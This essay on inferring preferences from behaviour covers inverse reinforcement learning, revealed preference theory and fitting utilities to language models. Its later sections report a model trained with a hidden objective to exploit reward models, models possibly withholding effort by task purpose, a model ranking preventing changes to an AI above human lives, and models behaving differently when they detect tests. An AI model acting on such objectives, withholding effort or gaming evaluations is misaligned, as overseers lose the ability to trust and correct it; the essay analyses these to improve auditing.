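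Because of the logarithm, the peak gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40 per cent, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. In the experiments with noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak. It still fitted well when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest copies, a line in $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

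Researchers can also test reward models using people's real judgements as the ground truth. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed collection of answers that people have already judged, and the score is how often the model picks the answer they preferred. This test takes few resources, but a language model in training will produce answers that are not in the collection, which probably helps explain why benchmark accuracy was such a poor guide in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

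The great advantage of a stand-in over a benchmark is that it can score any answer that optimisation produces, but it may be easier to copy than a person. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another, and their stand-in and copies were all built on GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues improved on this by drawing the stand-in and the copies from different families of models, but they leave the test with human preferences to future work. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design omits the difference between what people choose and what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human judgements to look as though it were grasping a ball. A copy that predicted those judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for doing this.

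### Preferences simple enough to set

A researcher can know an agent's preferences by design only if they are simple enough to put into a program, a payment or the rules of a game. Nobody can specify most of what people care about in this way, which is why people want to infer it from behaviour. The agents available for testing therefore don't have the kind of preferences that make inference hard in the cases that matter, those that nobody can write down. Language models trained to pursue a hidden objective are more complicated test subjects, but somebody could still write the objective down.

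These tests can't certify a good method, but they can rule out one that fails even when all its assumptions are true. Doing worse than another method in these tests isn't enough to rule a method out, since the reward formula that came second with trained agents in Orsini and colleagues' experiments came first with people.

Using human subjects doesn't remove the problem, because the design can change how they choose. Suppose an experimenter pays Helen £20 for every evening she spends inside the café. He now knows one thing she wants, but she will probably check what day it is before she sets out. A model of her memory built from these evenings will be wrong about the evenings when nobody pays her, which is when she could use a reminder.

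## Checks when nobody knows the true preferences

On an ordinary evening nobody pays Helen to go to the café, so an observer doesn't know her true preference and can't compare his inference with it. He can still test what the inference implies. The easiest test is whether her choices fit any stable preferences at all. Predicting her choices on evenings he hasn't seen is harder, and predicting them when her circumstances change is harder still. Passing any of these tests rules out some rival explanations of her behaviour, but never all of them.

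### Do the choices fit any preferences at all?

Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on coffee and cake. In the first week a coffee costs £1 and a cake £2, and she buys two coffees and four cakes. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys four coffees and two cakes. The second basket would have cost only £8 in the first week, so buying the first revealed that she preferred it. But in the second week the first basket would have cost only £8, and she bought the second. If she always likes having more, no set of preferences fits both purchases.

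She has broken the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Buying one basket when another costs no more reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other costs less, she strictly prefers the first. GARP forbids any chain of such preferences that returns to its starting point and includes a strict one. *Afriat's theorem*, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, states that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that builds the function from numbers satisfying

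$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for all } s, t$$

Here $x_t$ is the basket she bought in week $t$, $p_t$ is the list of prices, $u_t$ is the basket's utility, and $\lambda_t$ is the positive value of an extra pound that week. In the example, the inequalities become $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. These can't both hold, because each basket would need a lower utility than the other. If she had instead bought six of the cheaper item and two of the more expensive one each week, each basket would have cost £14 in the other week, and many utility functions would fit.

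The test works only because it assumes that people prefer more to less. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, without an assumption like this, a constant utility function fits every possible record of choices, as the all-zero reward function does in IRL.

People often break the rule slightly, so economists also measure how badly they break it. To calculate Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, they count a basket as affordable only if it costs less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. In both weeks the shopper spent £10 and the rival basket cost £8, so her index is 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets a low index as spending more money than necessary to reach a given level of utility. On this reading, she chose like someone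 with stable preferences who wastes up to a fifth of her money.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used such scores in a large experiment. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. Only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. Consistency varied widely within and between social groups. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the experiment, although it doesn't show that consistent choosing made anyone richer.

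A good score means little if the test was too easy. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's budget changes, she can't contradict herself as long as she spends it all. Even with the coffee and cake prices above, a person who picked a random point on each week's budget line would contradict herself only one time in nine. The 25 rounds in Choi and colleagues' experiment give 300 pairs of budget lines, many of which cross, so someone choosing at random would almost certainly contradict herself at least once. Economists therefore compare people's scores with those of simulated random choosers facing the same budgets.

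A high score on a demanding test rules out random choice, and makes it unlikely that the person's preferences changed from one round to the next. It doesn't rule out a mistake that she makes every time. Someone who puts all her tokens in the blue account in every round gets a perfect score, because she chooses as if only blue tokens mattered. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever the red account offered more tokens, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red instead. Helen's evening walks are consistent in the same way.

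### Predicting behaviour the observer has not seen

An observer can infer preferences from some of a person's choices and then try to predict the rest. A reward function with many parameters may fit only chance patterns in the choices used to infer it, and successful predictions show that it has captured more than that.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned a weight for each feature from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

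On average, the predicted route shared 78.79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, but only 52.98 per cent of the routes matched the prediction for at least nine-tenths of their distance. A much simpler model, which predicts that every driver takes the fastest route given the speed of each road, scored 72.38 per cent on the first measure and 43.12 per cent on the second. Most of the model's success therefore comes from taxi drivers' preference for fast routes, which nobody needed to infer. The learned preferences gave a statistically significant improvement over the simpler model.

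Two rival IRL methods predicted routes almost as well. One looks for weights that make the driver's route better than all others by a wide margin, and its predictions matched the actual routes for 75.29 per cent of the distance. The other assumes that drivers choose noisily at each junction, and it matched up to 77.74 per cent. The three methods make different assumptions about how people choose, but an observer ranking them by predictive accuracy would find only a few percentage points between them.

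*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million later ones. The baseline chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For drivers worldwide, the share of trips whose route was predicted exactly rose from about 43 per cent with the baseline to about 50 per cent with the model, a relative gain of 16 per cent. For riders of mopeds and scooters, whose data came from a smaller area, it rose from about 45 to about 56 per cent, a relative gain of 24 per cent.

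It is less clear how much of this improvement reflects preferences. In nine trial cities, a neural network that scored roads by general characteristics, such as surface and speed limit, raised exact route matches for drivers from 42.7 to 46.3 per cent. Adding a separate reward for every stretch of road raised them to 50.3 per cent. More than half of the gain therefore came from learning that people use particular roads, without learning why.

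Barnes and colleagues describe a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned model therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned model compensated for the error by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. This improved its predictions, but anyone who read the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like that stretch. If the map were corrected and the reward left in place, the model would overrate the road. Barnes and colleagues say that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

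The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of these drivers were presumably following the app's route, in which case their behaviour is partly evidence of what the app recommended.

Testing predictions on held-out data can't distinguish two reward functions that imply the same behaviour in the conditions where the data were collected, such as Maria's and Joan's on the old bus route. It also can't show that an observer is wrong to think Helen likes the shut café, because he correctly predicts that she will go there next Monday.

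### Letting an inferred driver drive

A small average error can hide a serious failure, even within the observed conditions. If a model predicts that a driver will hit the car in the next lane, the predicted path may still be quite close to the real one, so the error measured as the distance between them will be small. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, therefore recommend checking first whether a model performs the same manoeuvre as the person, and only then how closely it matches the details.

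They tried this on a model copied from an earlier controller for self-driving cars, which used IRL to predict how nearby humans would drive. The model's reward function has four features: keeping to a preferred speed, staying near the middle of a lane, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles. The data were 5,581 lane changes on German motorways, filmed by drones. The researchers fitted a separate reward function to each lane change, put a simulated driver with that reward function in the same situation, and gave it the exact future paths of all the other cars.

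The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In the other 3,279 cases, the simulated drivers behaved as follows.

| What the simulated driver did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

None of the people had crashed or left the road. Even the simulated drivers that changed lanes tended to do so later, when they were closer to hitting the car in front.

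This is strong evidence against the model, because each simulated driver faced the same situation its reward had been inferred from. It doesn't show which part of the model was wrong, because behaviour tests the reward function and the behavioural model together, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect. The planning horizon may have been too short. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, about six metres at the average speed in these data, and people start thinking about overtaking much sooner. The features may also be at fault. The researchers took each car's highest recorded speed as its driver's preferred speed, but someone who speeds up to overtake may not want to go that fast the whole way. In nearly all the failed cases, the fitting procedure seemed to be pushing towards a reward for departing from that speed.

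### Forecasting the response to something new

A stronger test is to infer preferences under one set of conditions and then predict what people will do under another. This can distinguish Maria from Joan, and it also helps rule out the trivial estimator, which predicts that nothing will change.

Mexico provided an unusually good opportunity for such a check. In 1997 its government started PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school at least 85 per cent of the time. The average payment, including some money for food, was about $55 a month, or a quarter of a family's income. To measure the programme's effect, the government chose 320 villages at random to start early, while another 186 waited.

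Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, modelled parents' decisions about when to have children and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model using only families who had not received grants, either because their village was still waiting or because the payments had not begun. They then used the model to forecast how families in the villages that received grants first would respond.

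The model uses differences in children's wages to estimate how parents would react to a school grant, even though none of the parents in the data had one. Suppose a boy could earn 100 pesos and the grant for attending school is 40. Sending him to school then costs the family 60 pesos instead of 100. Boys in some villages already earn less than boys in others, so the model can use these differences to estimate how parents respond when school costs them less.

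For children aged 12 to 15 in the early villages, the model forecast attendance of 74.9 per cent for girls and 77.1 per cent for boys, very close to the actual 74.4 and 76.3 per cent. But attendance was already fairly high without the grants, so predicting the increase is a harder test. For girls in the early villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, and the measured increase was between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the comparison. For boys it predicted a similar increase, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not distinguishable from zero.

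So the figure for boys' attendance was right partly by luck. The model tended to put attendance without a grant a few points too low and made the boys' response too large, and the two errors offset each other. It did worse for children who had finished primary school but fallen behind, overestimating their attendance under the programme by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. (The experiment did not measure the effect on these smaller groups precisely.)

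Even with these errors, the test gives much better support than another year of the same data would. Researchers commonly adjust a model until it fits their data, as Todd and Wolpin point out, and this makes a good fit to that data less convincing. Todd and Wolpin also describe an earlier test of this kind, in which Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire. A model of the workers' preferences, fitted to data from before the offer, forecast the departures better than a statistical model that left preferences out.

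The Mexican forecast assumed that a peso of grant affects parents in the same way as a peso of lost wages, and the experiment later allowed others to check this. In *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010), Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago fitted a different model to boys in both sets of villages and let the two effects differ. The estimated weight on the grant was about four times the weight on wages, and a statistical test firmly rejected equality. When they fitted a version to the waiting villages alone, they had to treat the grant as a cut in wages. That version predicted that enrolment would rise by 3.1 percentage points, while the experiment showed a rise of about 5. The version fitted to both sets predicted 4.7, but the data used to fit it already included the effect of the grants.

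Attanasio and colleagues suggest that extra money may be worth a different amount to a family when the child is in school. Another possibility is that mothers, who received the grant, spend it differently from the way a family spends a son's wages. Either way, a forecast based on wages treated the grant as equivalent to a change in the child's wages, but parents did not. The programme also raised children's wages by about 6 per cent by taking children out of the labour market. A model of parents' preferences can't predict this rise unless it also includes how employers respond.

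A successful forecast rules out only the explanations that would have led to a different forecast. Suppose one father keeps his son at home because he cares little about schooling, and another because he underestimates how much it would raise his son's earnings. Both might respond to a grant in the same way. The difference matters to a school inspector who wants to help, because telling the fathers what educated people earn might persuade the second but not the first. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to change the fathers' beliefs about earnings while keeping the cost of schooling the same.

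The forecast also becomes less trustworthy the more the new conditions differ from the tested ones. Attanasio and colleagues used their model to simulate what would happen if the government stopped paying grants for primary school, which nearly all the children attended anyway, and spent the money on larger grants for older children. In the simulation, the effect on older children's enrolment almost doubled at no extra cost. This policy is close to the one tested in the experiment, since it only changes the size of a grant that families already receive. A forecast about abolishing school fees in a city would have much less evidence to support it.

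### Evidence that does not come from the choices

Experimenters can sometimes change what an animal wants and see whether the inferred rewards change with it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues did this with the worm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018). Worms kept at one temperature with food later seek that temperature, while worms that starved there avoid it. The researchers inferred each group's rewards from its tracks across a plate that was warmer at one end. The inferred value of a position depended on the temperature for both groups, but for the fed worms it also depended on how fast the temperature was changing.

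*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), applies a similar idea to thirsty and non-thirsty mice exploring a maze with a water spout. The method lets the rewards change over time, as they should if an animal drinks until it has had enough. It inferred a strong reward at the spout for the thirsty mice.

Before we watch a thirsty mouse run through a maze, we already have good reason to think it wants water. If an IRL method had found no reward for water, we would blame the method. This check is weaker than knowing the whole reward function, because nobody knows how much a mouse values water compared with exploring. The worm may not want anything, and the method would still infer a reward if the worm were following a fixed rule for turning.

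Another check is to look at the reward function itself. Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights they inferred for taxi drivers into seconds, so a reader can judge whether the penalty for a hard left turn is believable. The model also included a 1.4-second penalty for each new stretch of road, which makes routes with many short streets less attractive. A neural network is much harder to read. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell used tools that highlight which parts of an input affect the output. They found that learned reward functions often relied on accidental features of the environment, which may stop being reliable when the environment changes. The tools also often highlighted changes in reward that made no difference to behaviour.

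Jenner and Gleave proposed a remedy for this second problem in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022). Before displaying a reward function, their method looks for a simpler equivalent, for example by removing potential shaping. People may then find it easier to see what the function rewards. But simplifying can also remove what the inspector needs to see. Joan's table, with its −9 for going out and its 10s at the bus stop, would look strange. After simplification it could become Maria's, which looks sensible, and the inspector would have no warning that the two women act differently when the route changes.

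Inspection is good at exposing inferred rewards that no sensible person could have, such as a fondness for gates. But inspectors rely on their own idea of what people want, so they will accept a plausible mistake and may reject a real but unusual preference.

When the agent is a person, we can also ask them. Joan could say that she hates leaving the house, which no number of evenings on the old route could establish. Helen could explain that she forgot it was Monday. But people's answers can be unreliable. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons between what people said they would pay for something and what they paid when the money was real. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in some it was many times larger.

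Behaviour isn't always a better guide to preferences than what people say. A smoker who says he wants to quit but keeps smoking may be deceiving himself about what he wants, or he may want to quit and be failing. What people say is useful mainly because it goes wrong for different reasons. Someone may misreport her preferences to impress an interviewer, while an inference from her behaviour may be wrong because the researcher modelled her memory badly or chose the wrong discount factor. The two sources are therefore less likely to agree on a wrong answer. If they disagree, at least one is misleading, but the observer needs further evidence to tell which.

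### Preferences made up on the spot

All these checks assume there is a preference to find. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment that casts doubt on this. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. A typical pair in this research has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. People often chose the safer bet. But when they were asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, they set a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

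Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so the reversal isn't due to people not caring about the answer. They argue that people work out a response when asked, and do so differently for different questions. People naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough for the risk, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

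An observer who had seen only her choices would infer that she prefers the safer bet, and one who had seen only her prices would infer the opposite. Each could find her perfectly consistent and predict her next ten answers to the same kind of question. They would discover the conflict only by comparing their results. More data would not correct either inference, because she may have had no preference between the bets until somebody asked.

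People still have some firm preferences. The two bets were almost equally good on average, but nobody's preference between $4 and $16 depends on how the question is put. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose counting one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. This rule keeps the preferences that her choices reveal consistently and leaves the options unranked where her choices conflict.

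This ranking can't be circular, even for someone whose choices are. Suppose she picks the safer bet over the riskier one, the riskier one over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. If somebody then offers her all three, whichever one she takes, she will have chosen it when something she had earlier picked over it was available. That comparison no longer counts, so the ranking has no circle. Someone whose choices never conflict gets the same ranking as in ordinary revealed preference theory.

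A criterion this cautious may leave many options unranked. Helen walks to the shut café on Mondays when nobody reminds her and stays at home when somebody does, so by the criterion neither is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. A memory test at her front door could provide that evidence. If the observer discards the Mondays on which she thought it was Tuesday, only those on which somebody reminded her remain, and by the criterion staying at home is better.

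The bidder at Armstrong's chocolate auction is a harder case. She offers €30 for the milk chocolate after hearing a low number and €50 after hearing a high one. She understands what she is buying both times, so there is no reason to discard either bid. A friend buying on her behalf can safely pay €25 and should refuse to pay €55, but her choices don't show whether he should pay €40.

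## Inferring what AI systems prefer

Once the bidder at the chocolate auction has heard a low number, an experimenter can't repeat the test as if they hadn't. If the observed agent is a language model, the experimenter can start a fresh copy, mention a high number instead, and run both versions a thousand times. The copies share no memory, so only the number differs. The experimenter can also put a model in situations that would be expensive or cruel to arrange for a person, and can record everything the model computes while producing its answer.

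A model is harder to study in other ways. It may detect signs of a test and behave differently. Much of the evidence also consists of answers about hypothetical outcomes, which may not match what the model does when given a real task. As with the worm that seeks a certain temperature, an inferred reward function may describe the model's behaviour well whether or not the model wants anything in the way a person does.

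### Recovering a training goal

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL could use a language model's output to infer the reward it was trained on. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They treated the trained models' text as expert demonstrations and the original models' text as examples of what to avoid, then looked for a reward function that scored the demonstrations much higher.

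The function inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84.2 per cent of test sentences as toxic or harmless, and the function inferred from the larger model correctly classified 88.5 per cent. When the toxicity training had gone badly, the smaller model's function did no better than chance.

These figures measure how well the inferred functions matched the labels on the test sentences, not how well they matched the reward used in training. Both functions matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so they must disagree with it about some sentences. The training examples also came sorted into toxic and harmless ones, so the observers knew in advance which property mattered. The result shows that IRL can build a good toxicity detector from a model's own representations of text, but it is weaker evidence that IRL could discover an unknown goal.

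Some ambiguity still remained, because successive rounds of fitting produced eight reward functions for the smaller model that classified sentences about equally well, though some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Part of this difference doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any choice. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength, since a developer can pick the function that suits the task, but a developer who does this is no longer inferring what the model was trained to do.

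In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to keep a range of candidate reward functions. They treat each exchange as a single decision, in which the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. This removes the transition dynamics and the discount factor. It also makes potential shaping harmless, because an amount that depends only on the prompt changes the reward of every answer to that prompt equally.

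After toxicity training, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's answer than for the original model's in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77.3 per cent for one with 8 billion. After training for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

Bou and colleagues also supplied the evidence in five batches and found that the range of plausible reward functions narrowed each time. Five rounds of inference gave a much narrower range than a single round, but almost the same accuracy, 75.2 per cent against 76.0. They take the narrowing as a sign that the ambiguity is decreasing. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same range whether the evidence arrives at once or in batches, so a narrower range is justified only to the extent that extra evidence supports it. The range can also be narrow and wrong, as it was for the observer who kept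 watching Helen without knowing that she forgets Mondays. Bou and colleagues considered only weighted sums of fixed features, and the true reward function may not be one of them.

Training new models on the inferred rewards was a harder test. A model trained on the reward estimated from the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With estimates from later batches, the new models wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with training on the true reward.

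The researchers also tested whether the range could help detect irrelevant marker words that they had added to some prompts. When they compared an answer to a marked prompt with an answer to an unmarked one, the inferred reward was more uncertain for the answer to the marked prompt 86 to 88 per cent of the time. A toxicity classifier told the two apart only 56 to 58 per cent of the time. An auditor could use this uncertainty to find the cases where the inferred reward is least reliable.

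### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) arranged a search by people who, unlike the previous two groups, did not know what kind of goal they were looking for. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when no user would want it, such as putting chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong. The model also did things of this kind that the training had never rewarded, which is a good reason to describe it as having an objective rather than a list of habits.

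Four teams then investigated the model, knowing nothing about its objective, and three of them identified it. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective, and using tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had no access to its training data or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

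Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could tell which teams were right. But it may have been easier to find than an accidental one, because the training data included documents describing the supposed tastes of reward models, and a search could turn them up. A tendency that a model acquires by accident may not be described in any document. The audit also involved only four teams and one model, too few to show how often such searches succeed.

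### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Researchers can ask an ordinary model to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order.

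They then fitted utilities to the choices with a model like the economists' one, in which each option carries a varying bonus, except that the bonus follows an ordinary bell curve:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average utility of outcome $x$, $\sigma_x$ is its spread, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If saving a painting has an average utility of 1, receiving a parrot has an average utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model chooses to save the painting 76 per cent of the time.

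The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities described its choices. The largest models' preferences among three sampled outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The most disturbing results were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. They fitted a curve for each country, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives, and worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. They did not get the figure by offering the model that trade. A modest error in the utilities can make a large difference to the exchange rate. If $a$ is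 1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that $b$ is higher for Japan by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Changing that gap by only 0.7 would make the rate about five to one or twenty to one.

### Order, wording and context

The order of the options matters when the choice is close. Offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever one was option A. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering "A" in both orders is how the model expresses indifference, and they count these answers as an even split. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices that were not used in the fitting. But a habit of answering "A" could also be overriding a slight preference. The observer again needs a behavioural model, here of how an AI system answers when it must choose between options it values almost equally.

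The rankings barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question in the middle of a programming task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a less superficial change by varying the job the model was doing when it chose. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

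The rankings from different contexts were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

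Exchange rates shifted more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This somewhat overstates the instability, for two reasons. First, the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate is the same in all five contexts. Second, Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as one utility divided by another, which becomes erratic when the second utility is close to zero. When they measured human lives against large sums of money, the rates still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

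The preferences themselves may not have changed. A ghostwriter who argues for lower taxes in one speech and higher taxes in another may have the same opinion throughout. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it thinks the readers expect. But the experiment shows that an exchange rate measured without any context doesn't necessarily hold when the model is working on a task. The question without a context also gave results among the furthest from the rest, so it wasn't a neutral middle case.

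According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), tiny changes in wording can swing a model between opposing views, but advanced models share a concentrated core of values when their answers are taken together. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether the cultural values that surveys find in models come from the models or from the survey design. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's choices may come from several rankings. Suppose a model ranks animals above art in half its runs and below art in the other half. Fitting a single set of utilities would make the model look indifferent between them, although it has a preference in every run.

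An observer can read these results cautiously by applying Bernheim and Rangel's rule for people who make conflicting choices. The observer accepts the comparisons that come out the same in every context, such as that a nuclear war is worse than losing some money, and leaves the others unranked. The unranked comparisons would likely include those between lives in different regions, which attracted most of the attention.

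### From choices to work

Fitted utilities may predict a model's answers to more questions of the same kind without predicting anything else it does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated preferences or values differed from those their choices revealed. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities affect how well a model works. The utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. One version of each request said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other version named an outcome it had ranked low.

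A panel of other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the model to make an effort, that piece won 76.8 per cent of the time against one written without the urging. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

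When the prize was something generally harmful, the piece written for it won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written for no prize. What the sponsor would fund could therefore affect the work, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that the models ignored the prize or didn't believe in it. The effect may come from training to avoid helping with harm, which need not be related to the fitted utilities.

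The experiment is good evidence against treating these utilities as motives in general, but it doesn't show that they never affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. Both results may be right, because giving advice is closer to choosing between outcomes than writing a good translation is.

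### Unwilling or unable

A model that does a task badly may be unable to do it well or may not be trying. The same ambiguity arises with people, but a model's situation is much easier to vary. An experimenter can give it the same task twice and change only the stated purpose. If the two versions are equally hard, a lack of ability should lower the results equally in both.

Suppose an experimenter gives a model two matched sets of a hundred coding tasks. The model completes 50 when told the work is for a hospital and 30 when told it is for a casino. It can evidently do about half of such tasks, so it leaves undone about twenty casino tasks that it could have completed.

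This inference depends on how well the tasks match. If the casino version used less familiar terms or left more unsaid, it could have been harder, and some of the gap would reflect ability. The comparison also does not explain why the model failed to complete 50 tasks for the hospital. It may have been unable to do them, or it may have held back for both the hospital and the casino. The gap shows that the purpose affected the work, but not which preference, rule or misunderstanding was responsible.

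### Models that react to being tested

Some models behave differently when they are being watched. In 2025 OpenAI and the research group Apollo tested a method for making two models less deceptive. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but that the models often realised they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from that awareness, and it is hard to say how much.

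Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests can't single out a model's objective under three assumptions:

- The tests cover only some of the situations that the model could meet.
- The model can react to cues that accompany testing.
- Two candidate objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout the tests and to different behaviour elsewhere.

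Both objectives then give the same test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

The proof is short because its third assumption, that the two objectives agree on every test, already implies that the tests can't separate them. This is true even for a model that doesn't notice it is being tested. Test awareness matters because it can make a larger set of tests useless. A test on ice will reveal that a self-driving car handles ice badly, but the car may pass if it drives carefully whenever it detects a test.

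Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. Visible guardrails mark the bridge in every test, but in real use they appear only half the time. The safe agent avoids the lava either way, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees no guardrails. Each agent failed in less than 0.01 per cent of its 100,000 test runs. In real use, the safe agent failed 0.02 per cent of the time and the other failed 48 per cent of the time.

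How far behaviour can differ between tests and real use depends on how easily the model can tell them apart:

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

$V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use. $I$ is the information, in natural-logarithm units, that all the model's observations give about whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and real use are equally common. For the guardrails, $I$ is 0.22, so the difference can't exceed 66 percentage points. If the tests were so realistic that the model could tell them from real use only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing, $I$ would fall to 0.005, and no behaviour could be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in the tests.

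This is the most practical part of the argument, because testers can use it to decide what to work on. But it is hard to apply to the behaviour people worry about most. Chances to do serious harm are rare in ordinary use, so a model could easily recognise a set of tests full of them from their frequency alone. If testers make them as rare as in real life, they will need an enormous number of tests to see any. A model that misbehaved in one conversation in a million would also stay well within the limit.

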